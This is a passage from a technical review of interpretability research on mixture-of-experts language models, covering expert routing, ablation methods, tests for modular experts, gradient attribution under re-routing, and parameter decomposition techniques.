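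When a model handled a language badly, it never routed text in that language to the shared experts. For Bambara, a West African language in which the models answered reading questions at close to chance level, routing diverged strongly from English in every layer. The correlation between a language's divergence from English and the model's reading accuracy in it was −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers and −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b. Routing for mathematical and medical text differed most from general text in the middle layers, which is the opposite of the pattern across languages, though the effect was milder.

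Bandarkar and colleagues then identified specialised experts by how much more often the router selected them for one kind of text than for general English. With a threshold of 30 percentage points, no expert in any of the models specialised in both a non-English language and mathematics or medicine. They call this a "very convincing display of language-task modularity", but such a strict threshold leaves few experts that could overlap. In the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, it selected only nine of the 512 experts for mathematics. Nine mathematics experts and, say, 20 language experts chosen at random from those 512 would have no member in common about 70% of the time. The threshold also ignores weaker preferences. Lasy and colleagues note that Spanish can be only a small part of what an expert does, even if the expert is often active on Spanish.

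The interventions are stronger evidence. The researchers raised the router scores of the experts most specialised in English mathematics problems while the models solved problems in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in gpt-oss-20b. A similar experiment with medical questions raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points. In English, where the models already used these experts, accuracy in mathematics fell slightly. The method helped only in the middle layers and did harm in the others.

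With 250 problems per language, a gain of 1.5 points is about 38 more correct answers out of 2,500. Bandarkar and colleagues adjusted the threshold and the strength of the intervention for each model. If they used the same problems to choose these settings, that could account for part of the small gain. But the gains appeared in all three models and on both tasks. They suggest that some of the experts a model uses for mathematics in English can do the same work in Swahili or Bengali, and that the router doesn't select them often enough.

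## Testing experts by removing them and tracing their effects

Routing counts can't show how much a model needs an expert, because an expert that runs on most tokens may add almost nothing to the answer, while one that seldom runs may be indispensable when it does. Labels and the trigger–target test can't show this either, since they also come from runs with every expert in place. To find out, researchers have to remove or alter the expert and measure what changes, and the result depends heavily on how they do this.

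### Masking an expert and zeroing its output

The earlier four-expert layer, with router probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, runs experts 1 and 2. If a researcher masks expert 1 by setting its router score to minus infinity, experts 2 and 3 run with weights 0.667 and 0.333. If the researcher zeroes expert 1's output instead, only $0.375\,E_2(x)$ remains.

Suppose again that, before weighting, expert 1 would raise the logit of some word by 2 and expert 2 would lower it by 1. The layer's total effect on the logit then depends on the intervention and, under masking, on expert 3:

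| Expert 3's effect before weighting | Intact layer | Expert 1 zeroed | Expert 1 masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | −0.375 | −0.667 |
| +2 | 0.875 | −0.375 | 0 |
| +5 | 0.875 | −0.375 | 1.0 |

Zeroing expert 1 always lowers the logit by 1.25, the expert's own contribution. Masking it can lower the logit by more, because expert 2 gets more weight, or by less, because expert 3 does similar work. It can also raise the logit above its original value. Zeroing therefore measures what an expert contributed, while masking measures how well the layer works without it. An expert can contribute a great deal and still make very little difference when it is masked.

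Zeroing an expert's output gives later layers a sum with a piece missing, which never happened in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the expert's average output instead of zeros.

### Whether usage predicts importance

Engineers who want to shrink an MoE model often delete the experts with the lowest usage statistics. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether four such statistics predict an expert's importance. The statistics were how often the router selects the expert, its average routing weight when selected, the average size of its activations, and how much those activations vary.

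They examined five layers in each of three models, OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, at 200 positions in encyclopedia text for each test. At each position, they zeroed the running expert with the highest value of the statistic and recorded the rise in loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token). Then they restored that expert and did the same with the lowest-ranked running expert. If the statistic tracked importance, the first rise would usually be larger. They summarised the differences between the two rises as Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

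Across the 60 combinations of statistic and layer, $d$ never exceeded 0.23, and none passed the two required significance tests. For comparison, the researchers ranked the experts by their routing weight at the position in question. In OLMoE's last layer, this ranking did predict importance ($d$ = 0.231). Engmann and colleagues argue that the experiment could therefore detect an effect where one existed.

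This comparison is weaker than it looks. One of the 60 combinations, in Qwen's last layer, had a $d$ of 0.222, but they dismissed it as noise because its p-value on the second test was 0.036. The successful control also failed that test, with a p-value of 0.019 against the corrected threshold of 0.01 that they set for the controls. With 200 positions, a $d$ below about 0.22 couldn't pass the threshold for the 60 combinations, so the experiment would miss most small effects.

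Taken together, the results also look less like pure noise. The average size of an expert's activations had a positive $d$ in 14 of the 15 layers, and the chance of getting 14 or more heads in 15 coin tosses is only about 1 in 2,000. The average $d$ was about 0.065, close to the 0.079 for the token's own routing weight. So average activation size is probably slightly related to importance, but far too weakly to identify the important expert at a given token.

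How often an expert runs may also predict how much damage its removal does overall. If two experts matter equally each time they run, but one runs ten times as often, removing that one does ten times as much damage. Engmann and colleagues excluded this effect by comparing experts only at positions where both were running, and they acknowledge that their results don't directly refute pruning, which deletes an expert everywhere.

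They also ran an experiment that explains why pruning by almost any statistic can seem to work. They zeroed up to seven of OLMoE's eight active experts, at one position and one layer at a time, starting with the highest routing weight. In the five early and middle layers they tested, removing seven raised the average loss by at most 0.083, which lowers the correct token's probability by about 8%. In the last layer, removing two raised the loss by 0.155 and removing seven raised it by 0.431. Even there the median rise was below 0.02, but in the worst 5% of positions the loss rose by at least 2.6, which makes the correct token about 14 times less likely. An average over all tokens can hide the few cases in which the experts are indispensable. The experiment doesn't show that OLMoE could do without seven experts in every layer at once, since the other layers were intact each time.

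### A pre-registered test of six expert families

Showing that experts form modules is harder than showing that they matter, because removing them must damage one ability and spare others. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested this on Command A+, an open-weight model from Cohere. The model has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion for each token. Each MoE layer runs 8 of its 128 routed experts plus a shared one.

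The researchers pre-registered six hypotheses, fixing the groups of experts and their supposed roles before removing anything. This kept them from choosing groups that happened to produce striking results. Three of the groups, which they call families, were for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, and the other three were for mathematics, code and general questions. Each family was the 16 experts with the highest lift, a measure of how strongly the router favours an expert for one kind of text.

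They masked each family in every MoE layer, so that other experts took over, and measured the rise in loss on several kinds of text. A family counted as a module if it met two conditions:

1. The rise on its own kind of text was larger than the average for random groups of 16 experts plus two standard deviations.
2. The largest rise on any other kind of text was at most a third of the rise on its own.

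The pre-registered version of this rule uses the measured effects as they are. A stricter version allows for sampling error by requiring that even the low end of the confidence interval for the family's own effect beats the random limit, and that the high end for the other effect stays below a third of that low end. These are the main results, with all effects given as increases in loss:

| Family | Effect on its own text | Limit from random groups | Largest other effect | Ratio of other to own | Pre-registered rule | Stricter rule |
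|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 | pass | pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 | pass | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 | fail | fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 | pass | fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 | fail | fail |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | not given | fail | fail |

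Masking the Arabic family raised the model's perplexity on Arabic Wikipedia articles from 8.2 to 49, far more than masking random groups did. The researchers had run the model with its expert weights compressed to four bits, so they repeated the test at higher precision and found an effect of 1.81, almost the same as before. The table's "largest other effect" covers only the same domain, so the table shows that the Arabic family is separate from other languages but not whether it is separate from mathematics or code.

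The paper's subtitle, that apparent modularity "mostly dissolves", refers to the stricter rule, which only one of six families passed. Three passed the pre-registered rule. Spanish passed by only 0.002 and failed by 0.015 at higher precision, while code missed by 0.009. Salomone and colleagues are right that a count this sensitive to small changes can't be trusted.

A family that fails the stricter rule may still be a module, though. The mathematics family had a lower ratio than the Arabic one, 0.22 against 0.24. It failed because its effects were small compared with the sampling error, and more test texts might have confirmed it as a module.

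The rule also doesn't account for the general damage that masking causes. Masking the Spanish family raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43, which the researchers describe as Spanish bleeding into Arabic, but this was below their limit of 0.64 for random groups on Arabic. The mathematics family's effect on general questions, 0.08, was also below the random limit of 0.19. Masking either family raised the loss on its own kind of text by more than twice the random limit. If the rule also compared the other effects with random groups, Spanish and mathematics would look considerably more modular. Code would still look doubtful, because its effect on mathematics, 0.17, was slightly above the random limit of 0.15.

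In their discussion, Salomone and colleagues attribute the Spanish result to experts shared with the Arabic family, although they say elsewhere that they didn't isolate the cause. Each family has 16 experts, and the two share 2 of them. Two groups of 16 experts chosen at random from 128 would also share 2 on average, since $16 \times 16 / 128 = 2$.

The method of grouping experts into families may have blurred real modules. According to the paper, a family is a list of 16 expert numbers, and the mask removes those numbers in every layer. But the numbering is arbitrary, so expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 30 in another. If expert 30 favours Arabic in one layer, a mask that removes it also removes expert 30 in every other layer, whatever those experts do. Each mask therefore removes an eighth of the routed experts, many of which may be irrelevant to the hypothesis.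 The paper doesn't list this among its limitations. Choosing the experts separately in each layer would be a better test.

The conclusions also depended on how damage was measured. Masking the code family did not change how many of 60 programming problems the model solved, but it raised the loss by 1.29 on the text of programming problems and by 0.62 on the text of mathematics problems. Masking the mathematics family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points (about four answers) on 25 mathematics problems and by 11 points (about nine answers) on 80 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark. By this measure, the family also seemed to contribute to general reasoning, but the samples were small, and part of the MMLU-Pro drop may reflect damage to mathematics because MMLU-Pro includes mathematics questions.

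Salomone and colleagues tested their method on a positive control, a case where it should find modules. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which Bandarkar and colleagues had reported separate experts for languages and for tasks. The sets of experts for two languages had an overlap of 0.60, compared with 0.19 for a language and a task, which agrees with the earlier report. But these figures describe which experts the router uses. The paper gives no results from masking experts in Qwen3, so the control supports the analysis of routing but doesn't show that the masking test can detect a module.

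They also masked up to 32 of the experts shared by the most subjects, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell gradually, by only about 11 points. The "standing committee" described earlier may therefore be in constant use without being hard to replace. The sample was small here too, but the lack of a sudden collapse suggests that the group doesn't depend on any single member.

The researchers suggest that Arabic stands out because a router can easily separate a language with its own script and vocabulary, while mathematics and code share machinery with other reasoning. But Chinese also has its own script, and its family failed both rules. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say why Arabic is special. They tested one model with one random seed, estimated the random limits from about ten groups, and had no negative control, such as a model known to lack modules. They also left out families for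 retrieval, agentic tasks and safety. They claim only that such tests need more than one corpus, measure and statistical rule, not that one family in six is typical of MoE models.

### Letting later layers re-route

As with activation patching, changing an expert in one layer can change which experts later routers select. Researchers can allow this (natural routing) to see what the altered model would do, or force later layers to keep their original selections (fixed routing) to see how the change passes through the experts that ran originally. If an intervention does serious damage with fixed routing but little with natural routing, the later layers have compensated by selecting other experts.

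Re-routing also makes gradient-based estimates less reliable. Researchers use these estimates to avoid running a separate experiment for every part of the model. They calculate how fast the answer's score changes as a part's output changes, then multiply this slope by the size of the planned change. One pass through the model gives estimates for thousands of parts. The method works if the score changes smoothly, but the selection of experts is discrete, so the score can jump when a different expert is selected.

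Suppose that a researcher gradually replaces one expert's output with another's. Let $t$ go from 0 for the original to 1 for the replacement, and let $f(t)$ be the score of the answer. A later layer runs whichever of experts A and B has the higher score. A's score is always 1, and B's is $0.8 + 0.4t$. If A runs, the answer's score is 2, and if B runs, it is −1. The layer switches from A to B at $t = 0.5$, so the true effect of the full replacement is −3. But the slope is zero everywhere except at the switch, where it doesn't exist, so a gradient estimate gives 0. Taking more gradients between 0 and 1 doesn't help. In general,

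$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \left[f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-)\right]$$

where each $\tau_j$ is a point at which the selection changes, and the bracket is the jump in the score there. Gradients can estimate the integral but not the sum of the jumps.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much this matters in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B. On 158 multiple-choice questions, they replaced an active expert with an inactive one in up to three layers, at the last token of the prompt. They then measured how much the gap changed between the correct answer's logit and the highest logit among the other answers. Their best baseline combines slopes and second derivatives at five points along the path.

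On 24 of the questions, they ran pairs and triples of replacements with both kinds of routing. The baseline's average error was 0.055 in Qwen and 0.122 in Gemma with natural routing, but only 0.00025 and 0.0014 with later selections fixed. Increasing the number of points from five to twenty barely reduced the error under natural routing. Changes in selection therefore cause nearly all of the baseline's error.

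Re-routing changed individual effects more than it changed their average size. Under fixed routing, the average size of the effects was 91% of its natural value in Qwen and 93% in Gemma. For a given intervention in Qwen, however, the natural and fixed effects differed by 0.058 on average, more than half the average natural effect of 0.108. In Gemma the difference was about 31% of the average effect. At least one later layer changed its experts in 91.5% of the interventions in Qwen and 83.5% in Gemma.

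Xu and colleagues propose a correction:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \hat{\Delta}_{\text{grad}} + S_{\text{nat}} - S_{\text{fix}}$$

The first term is a gradient estimate that includes a second derivative. The other two come from a simplified copy of the model's response, which the researchers build from one unaltered run. They record the router scores and the outputs of candidate experts, including those that did not run, along with derivatives linking each layer to later ones. They use these to predict, layer by layer, which scores will change and which experts will switch. They calculate the response once with switching allowed and once without, and the difference estimates the effect that the gradient estimate leaves out.

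Compared with the five-point baseline, the correction lowered the error by 60–63% on three sets of questions in Qwen and by 22–47% in Gemma. It also found more of the five most influential interventions from 32 combinations of replacements. In Qwen, the share found rose from 63% to 79%. In Gemma, it rose from 78% to 83%, an increase about the same size as its standard error.

For now, the method is mainly useful for understanding the problem. Running the model on all 32 combinations took about two seconds, while building the simplified response took over a minute, even before computing any gradients. In an earlier test at the lower numerical precision common in practice, the correction reduced the error by only about 6% in Qwen and 14% in Gemma. Also, Xu and colleagues replaced experts rather than removing them, so their figures may not apply to masking or zeroing.

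*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports a related failure in integrated gradients, a method that adds up slopes along a path so that the parts' contributions should sum to the total change in the score. When the routers reselected experts at each step, the sum differed from the true change by a large and unstable amount. Holding the selection fixed removed most of the discrepancy in the main model, though less cleanly in Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral.

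### Nudging the router to find "driver experts"

Researchers can also alter an expert's influence without removing it. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, distinguish domain experts, which the router selects often and confidently for one kind of task, from driver experts, which have a large causal effect on the output. To find the drivers, they shift an expert's router score by one unit and measure how much the model's predictions change:

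$$CE(e_i) = D_{KL}\big(P(X)\,\Vert\,Q_i(X)\big)$$

Here $P$ is the original distribution over next tokens and $Q_i$ is the distribution after the shift.

This measures how much changing an expert's weight affects the output, which is different from how much the layer needs that expert. In the four-expert layer, raising expert 1's score by one unit changes the weights of experts 1 and 2 from 0.625 and 0.375 to about 0.82 and 0.18. If the two experts have the same output, the layer's output doesn't change, even if the layer depends on what they produce. Raising expert 3's score by one unit lifts its probability from 0.15 to about 0.32 and lowers expert 2's from 0.30 to about 0.24, so expert 3 replaces expert 2. An expert just below the cut-off can therefore seem influential because the shift causes a swap.

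Hu and colleagues then multiplied the scores of domain or driver experts by factors such as 1.2 or 0.8 in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE. On a test of recognising emotions in dialogue, strengthening the driver experts raised Mixtral's accuracy from 51.4% to 56.9%, and weakening them lowered it to 43.1%. On MMLU, the same adjustments changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all three models.

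The paper reports no comparison with random experts, so the losses may come from disturbing a trained router at all, whichever experts are chosen. The gains are harder to explain that way, because arbitrary changes would seldom improve a model. But one row of the results table is probably a copying error. In mathematics, the accuracies after strengthening domain experts and after strengthening driver experts are identical to four decimal places in all three models. The two sets can't be the same experts, because weakening them gave different accuracies. Multiplying an expert's score by 1.2 is also an unreliable way to strengthen it, because this lowers the score if it is negative.

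### Tracing an expert's selection back to attention heads

Because attention comes before the MoE part of each layer, it can influence which experts run. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, studied this with factual prompts such as "The capital of Canada is the city of". They report a correlation of 0.68 between an attention head, a unit that selects and copies information from earlier tokens, and an expert in a later layer of Qwen1.5-MoE. Both might respond to country names without either affecting the other, so the researchers also intervened.

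When the researchers suppressed attention head 12 in layer 19, the average routing probability of the top four experts fell by 54%, and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of the correct answers fell by 29%. MRR is the average of one divided by the correct answer's position in the model's ranking, so correct answers in positions 1, 2 and 4 give $(1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58$. The researchers then forced expert 59 in layer 20 to run, which they say "recovered 85% of the original MRR". If this means that MRR rose from 71% to 85% of its original value, forcing the expert to run reversed about half of the loss.

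The experiment shows that a head can affect both routing and answers, but not that this head has a special role in selecting experts. Li and colleagues report no results for suppressing other heads, and many heads in the same layer might alter routing as much. One of the paths they trace runs from a head in layer 22 to an expert in layer 21. Information can't flow backwards through the layers, so this path is impossible unless the paper numbers heads and experts differently.

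They also blocked the experts with the most neurons that mattered for each type of fact. After they blocked ten experts, the score for capital cities fell from 0.71 to 0.40 in Qwen1.5-MoE and from 1.0 to 0.76 in OLMoE. The abstract gives OLMoE's loss as 76%, but the table shows a fall to 0.76, a loss of 24%. OLMoE was therefore more robust than Qwen on this task, contrary to the paper's claim that deeper models with shared experts, such as Qwen, tolerate failures better. Qwen was more robust on birthplaces and national languages. These tests also did not block random groups of experts for comparison.

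Their evidence for a division of labour between shared and routed experts has a similar gap. The correct answer was among Qwen's top ten predictions 3% of the time with only the shared expert running, 0% with only the top routed expert, and 82% with both. So answering these prompts requires both, but the results don't show that the shared expert handles basic processing and the routed one adds the specific fact. To support that, the researchers would need to find a task the model can still do without one of the experts but not without the other.

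### Circuit tracing when selection is discrete

Tracing a single head or expert leaves out most of the computation. In dense models, researchers can trace more of it with attribution graphs, which connect the features active on a prompt to the later features and outputs they influence. The features usually come from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input.

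*The Router Already Knows* (2026) adapts transcoders to MoE layers by predicting the output of each selected expert from the input the experts share. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, suggest that researchers could often use neurons instead. In late layers of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, features that closely match a single neuron account for about half of transcoder activity. Using a layer's most active neurons, followed by one trained linear correction, also preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reproduced the layer's output less exactly. MoE models might suit this approach because they have so many neurons. Neurons in Gemma 4 26B-A4B matched specific two-word phrases in 20.1% of cases, compared with almost none in the dense model.

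A graph of what the experts computed may show that expert 2 contributed to an answer, but not why the router chose it over expert 3. To explain that choice, researchers also have to trace the gap between the two experts' scores. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) did this in models with two active experts per layer, by attributing the gap between the second- and third-ranked experts' scores to earlier components. The attributions identified meaningful sources, but gradients were as good or better at predicting which interventions would have the largest effects. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' findings, because gradients can describe how a component changes the scores, which vary smoothly, even though the output jumps when one score overtakes another.

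Such a jump can also have several causes, none of which is enough alone. In the four-expert layer, expert 2's score is 0.69 higher than expert 3's. Suppose two earlier components each contribute 0.4 to this gap. Removing either leaves expert 2 ahead, but removing both puts expert 3 ahead. A researcher who tests components one at a time would conclude that neither affects the selection.

### What a convincing test needs

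A researcher who wants to show that a set of experts is a module for Arabic should compare it with random control groups that match it in both size and the share of Arabic tokens they handle. Experts chosen because they favour Arabic run more often on Arabic text than random ones do, so masking them forces more replacements per token. Matching the share of tokens would show whether the damage comes from losing specialised experts or just from disturbing more of the routing.

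The researcher also needs to test abilities that the removed experts are not thought to support. Studies of brain lesions do the same, because damage to one ability is weak evidence of specialisation unless other abilities survive. The tests should cover related languages as well as distant abilities such as arithmetic, and use texts that were not used to choose the experts. Each task needs its own baseline, measured by removing experts at random, because removing any experts harms some abilities more than others.

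Several kinds of ablation are necessary because each can mislead in a different way. If zeroing the experts or substituting their average outputs ruins the model's Arabic but masking them doesn't, the experts contribute to Arabic but others can replace them. If only masking causes damage, the replacement experts or the new weights may be responsible, and the masked experts may be unimportant.

The researcher can check for compensation in later layers by repeating the removal with natural and fixed routing. They can also remove likely substitutes together. If removing expert set A or set B alone raises the loss by 0.1, but removing both raises it by 1.5, each set was compensating for the other's removal. Neither is a separate module for Arabic, even though the model needs at least one of them.

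## Other ways to divide a model into parts

Engineers divide a model into experts to save computation, and training then adjusts the experts to lower the loss. Neither step favours parts that a person can understand or remove one at a time. Some researchers therefore look for better parts inside trained networks, while others redesign the experts to make each one easier to interpret.

### Grouping neurons

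An early approach treats a network as a graph. The neurons are its nodes, and the absolute size of each weight is the strength of a connection. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for the division into groups $A_1, A_2, \dots$ with the smallest normalised cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_i \frac{\text{cut}(A_i)}{\text{vol}(A_i)}$$

Here $\text{cut}(A_i)$ is the total weight of the connections between a group and the rest of the network, and $\text{vol}(A_i)$ adds up the total connection weight of each neuron in the group. Suppose two neurons in one layer each connect to two in the next, and each group contains one neuron from each layer. If the weights are 1 within groups and 0.1 between them, each group has a cut of 0.2 and a volume of 2.2, so the n-cut is about 0.18. If all four weights were 0.55, the n-cut would be 1. Trained networks usually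 had lower n-cuts than untrained ones, and often lower than random networks with the same distribution of weights.

A group of strongly connected neurons doesn't necessarily do a distinct job. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for function more directly by learning which weights a network needs for each part of a task. The networks they studied tended to use different weights for different operations, but rarely reused the same weights when a task needed the same operation in two places.

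*MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) turned such groups into experts. It split the feed-forward layers of trained dense models into sets of neurons that have similar weights or are often active together, and added routers to select among them. The converted models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10–30% of the feed-forward parameters for each input. This shows that dense layers already rely largely on a small fraction of their neurons for each input, but the aim was again to save computation.

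Superposition limits any method that sorts neurons into groups. When two neurons store three features, for example as directions 120 degrees apart, no grouping of the neurons can separate the features.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves, so one neuron can belong to many parts. The matrix that stores those three features in two neurons is a sum of three matrices with one non-zero column each:

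$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5 & -0.5\\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & -0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0.87 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0 & -0.5\\ 0 & 0 & -0.87\end{pmatrix}$$

If only the second feature is present, the input is (0, 1, 0) and only the middle matrix on the right affects the output. A researcher could remove or halve the other two without changing it. Splitting the original matrix by rows would also give parts that add up to it, but the second feature would then need both parts.

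Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025 as attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They set three requirements for the parts, which they call components:

1. Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's original weights.
2. Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
3. Simplicity: each component involves as few layers, and as few independent directions within them, as possible.

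Every APD component is as large as the whole network, so a hundred components take a hundred times the memory. The researcher also has to choose in advance how many components are active on each input, and the method uses gradients to estimate which ones matter.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed these obstacles with a method called SPD. It divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

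$$W \approx \sum_{c} U_c V_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads the input along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A small auxiliary network predicts the causal importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

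$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

with $r_c$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. A necessary subcomponent always has a mask of 1, while a removable one can have any value from 0 to 1. Training penalises any change in the network's output under these masks, and it also penalises high importance values, so a subcomponent keeps a high value only if the output suffers without it.

The random masks are a stricter test than removing all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose one part raises an answer's logit by 1 and another lowers it by 1. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one shifts it, so SPD has to treat both as important.

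### Toy models with a known answer

SPD's main evidence comes from small networks in which the researchers could work out the right decomposition. One network stored five features in two dimensions, and another stored 40 features in ten dimensions. In both, SPD recovered one subcomponent per feature. The subcomponents had a cosine similarity of 1.000 to the true weights, and their lengths were within about 1% of the correct values. APD's components were about 10% too short.

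The researchers then inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, in the middle of the two-dimensional network. A sparse autoencoder or transcoder could split this step into more and more features as its dictionary grew. SPD could use up to 20 subcomponents but used only two for the identity matrix, the fewest that can add up to it. APD failed on this network.

A third network had to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. SPD split the network's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function, each spread over many neurons. It left the output matrix as a single block of 50 subcomponents that were active together, whereas APD had split that matrix into about 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues believe APD was wrong, but they acknowledge they didn't know the right answer for this matrix beforehand. SPD's result also depended on how strongly it penalized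 importance. When the penalty was too strong, SPD split the output matrix into roughly one part per function, much as APD had. Researchers can tune the penalty when they know what parts to expect, but they don't know this for a language model.

### A whole language model in 38,912 pieces

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a complete language model for the first time. The model is a dense four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds masks optimised to do as much damage as possible, because random masks may miss harmful combinations.

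VPD also adds a new measure of simplicity, because a rank-one subcomponent can still do two jobs. Some subcomponents responded to one kind of text when the input lay strongly along $V_c$ and to an unrelated kind when it lay strongly in the opposite direction. The new measure penalises a subcomponent that is fully important on $n$ tokens in proportion to $n \log_2(1+n)$. This expression equals 25.4 for one subcomponent needed on eight tokens, but totals 18.6 for two needed on four tokens each, so training favours the split.

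The researchers gave the method 38,912 subcomponents, and it used about 10,000. On average, 205 had some importance for any one token. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to coordinating conjunctions or to the first character of an emoticon.

How well these pieces reproduce the model depends on which of them are switched on. The last column below gives the share of the original training after which the model itself had the same loss:

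| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents does more harm than scaling them at random, so together they still contribute something. An optimiser that searches for the worst masks can do far more damage. After 20 steps of this search, the model's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original ones. After 320 steps the divergence was 40.2, which means the two sets of predictions had almost nothing in common. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, since an optimiser can exploit tiny interference that never matters in practice,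 but they would like more robustness than VPD achieves.

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, and the second layer of this model has a head that mostly attends to the previous token. VPD attributed that behaviour to a pair of subcomponents, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, which both extend across several heads. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. The built-in division into heads therefore splits what seems to be a single mechanism, and the division into experts could do the same.

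The number of subcomponents the method uses is also reassuringly stable. When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, the method always used between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the 10,000 above), while transcoders used more features whenever more were available.

The method is less consistent in which subcomponents it finds. In two decompositions of the same model from different random starts, the best-matching vectors had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. This could be harmless where several subcomponents form a block, because a block can be divided along different axes and still do the same thing, as with the identity matrix. Elsewhere, it would mean that the method does not reliably find the same set of mechanisms.

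As a practical test, the researchers edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model completed every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. They say they picked the task because it seemed to involve few subcomponents.

### Attempts to reach larger models

The September 2026 review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks (2026)* reports that parameter decomposition reaches models of about $10^8$ parameters, which are 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the Gemma 2 models for which public sparse autoencoders exist. One way around this limit is to explain only part of what a model does. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to GPT-2 small using two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. With so little data, the unused subcomponents can learn computations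 that the original model never performed.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, guard against this by training on ordinary text as well as the target text. Each weight matrix also has a catch-all part for everything that isn't needed for the target text. The catch-all stays fully on for ordinary text, but the worst-case masks can remove any amount of it on the target text, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output there without it.

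They applied this to CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, in the four-layer model that VPD had decomposed. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these subcomponents predicted CSS much as the original did, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. The divergence was at least 2 on every other language tested.

Most of the 1,638 subcomponents couldn't count as a CSS module, because many also matter for other text. The researchers shortlisted those that were often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents made predictions of CSS worse and left the other languages unchanged, which meets the requirement that damage to a module be selective. But because the researchers had chosen subcomponents that were rarely active on other text, removing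 them was already likely to have little effect there.

One experiment targeted how a model with 12 layers and 85 million non-embedding parameters completes two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Programmers almost always complete these with "np" and "pd". Removing a few subcomponents erased either completion. Swapping the directions that two pairs of subcomponents write to made the model give each library the other's abbreviation, with almost no effect on other text. The swap is an independent check because the subcomponents were trained to be removable but not to be rewirable.

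Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that such decompositions can miss redundant mechanisms. If either of two parts is enough to produce an answer, the method can count one as important and leave the other out.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) covers the largest models so far. It decomposes one weight matrix from each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. The method links each subcomponent to a feature of a jointly trained sparse autoencoder, and the subcomponent is on only when that feature is active. It checks whether the subcomponents reproduce the output of the chosen matrix, rather than the model's final output.

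Cao and colleagues compared the methods by giving a language model four texts that activated one subcomponent and one that activated another, and asking it to pick the odd one out. On the Gemma matrix, it succeeded 62% of the time with the new method and 20% of the time, which is chance, with VPD. But the new method scales partly because it drops two requirements: that the parts add up to the original weights, and that unimportant parts be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues dropped them because including them had mixed or harmful effects. Without them, the method is close to a transcoder, which they describe as a special case of their formulation.

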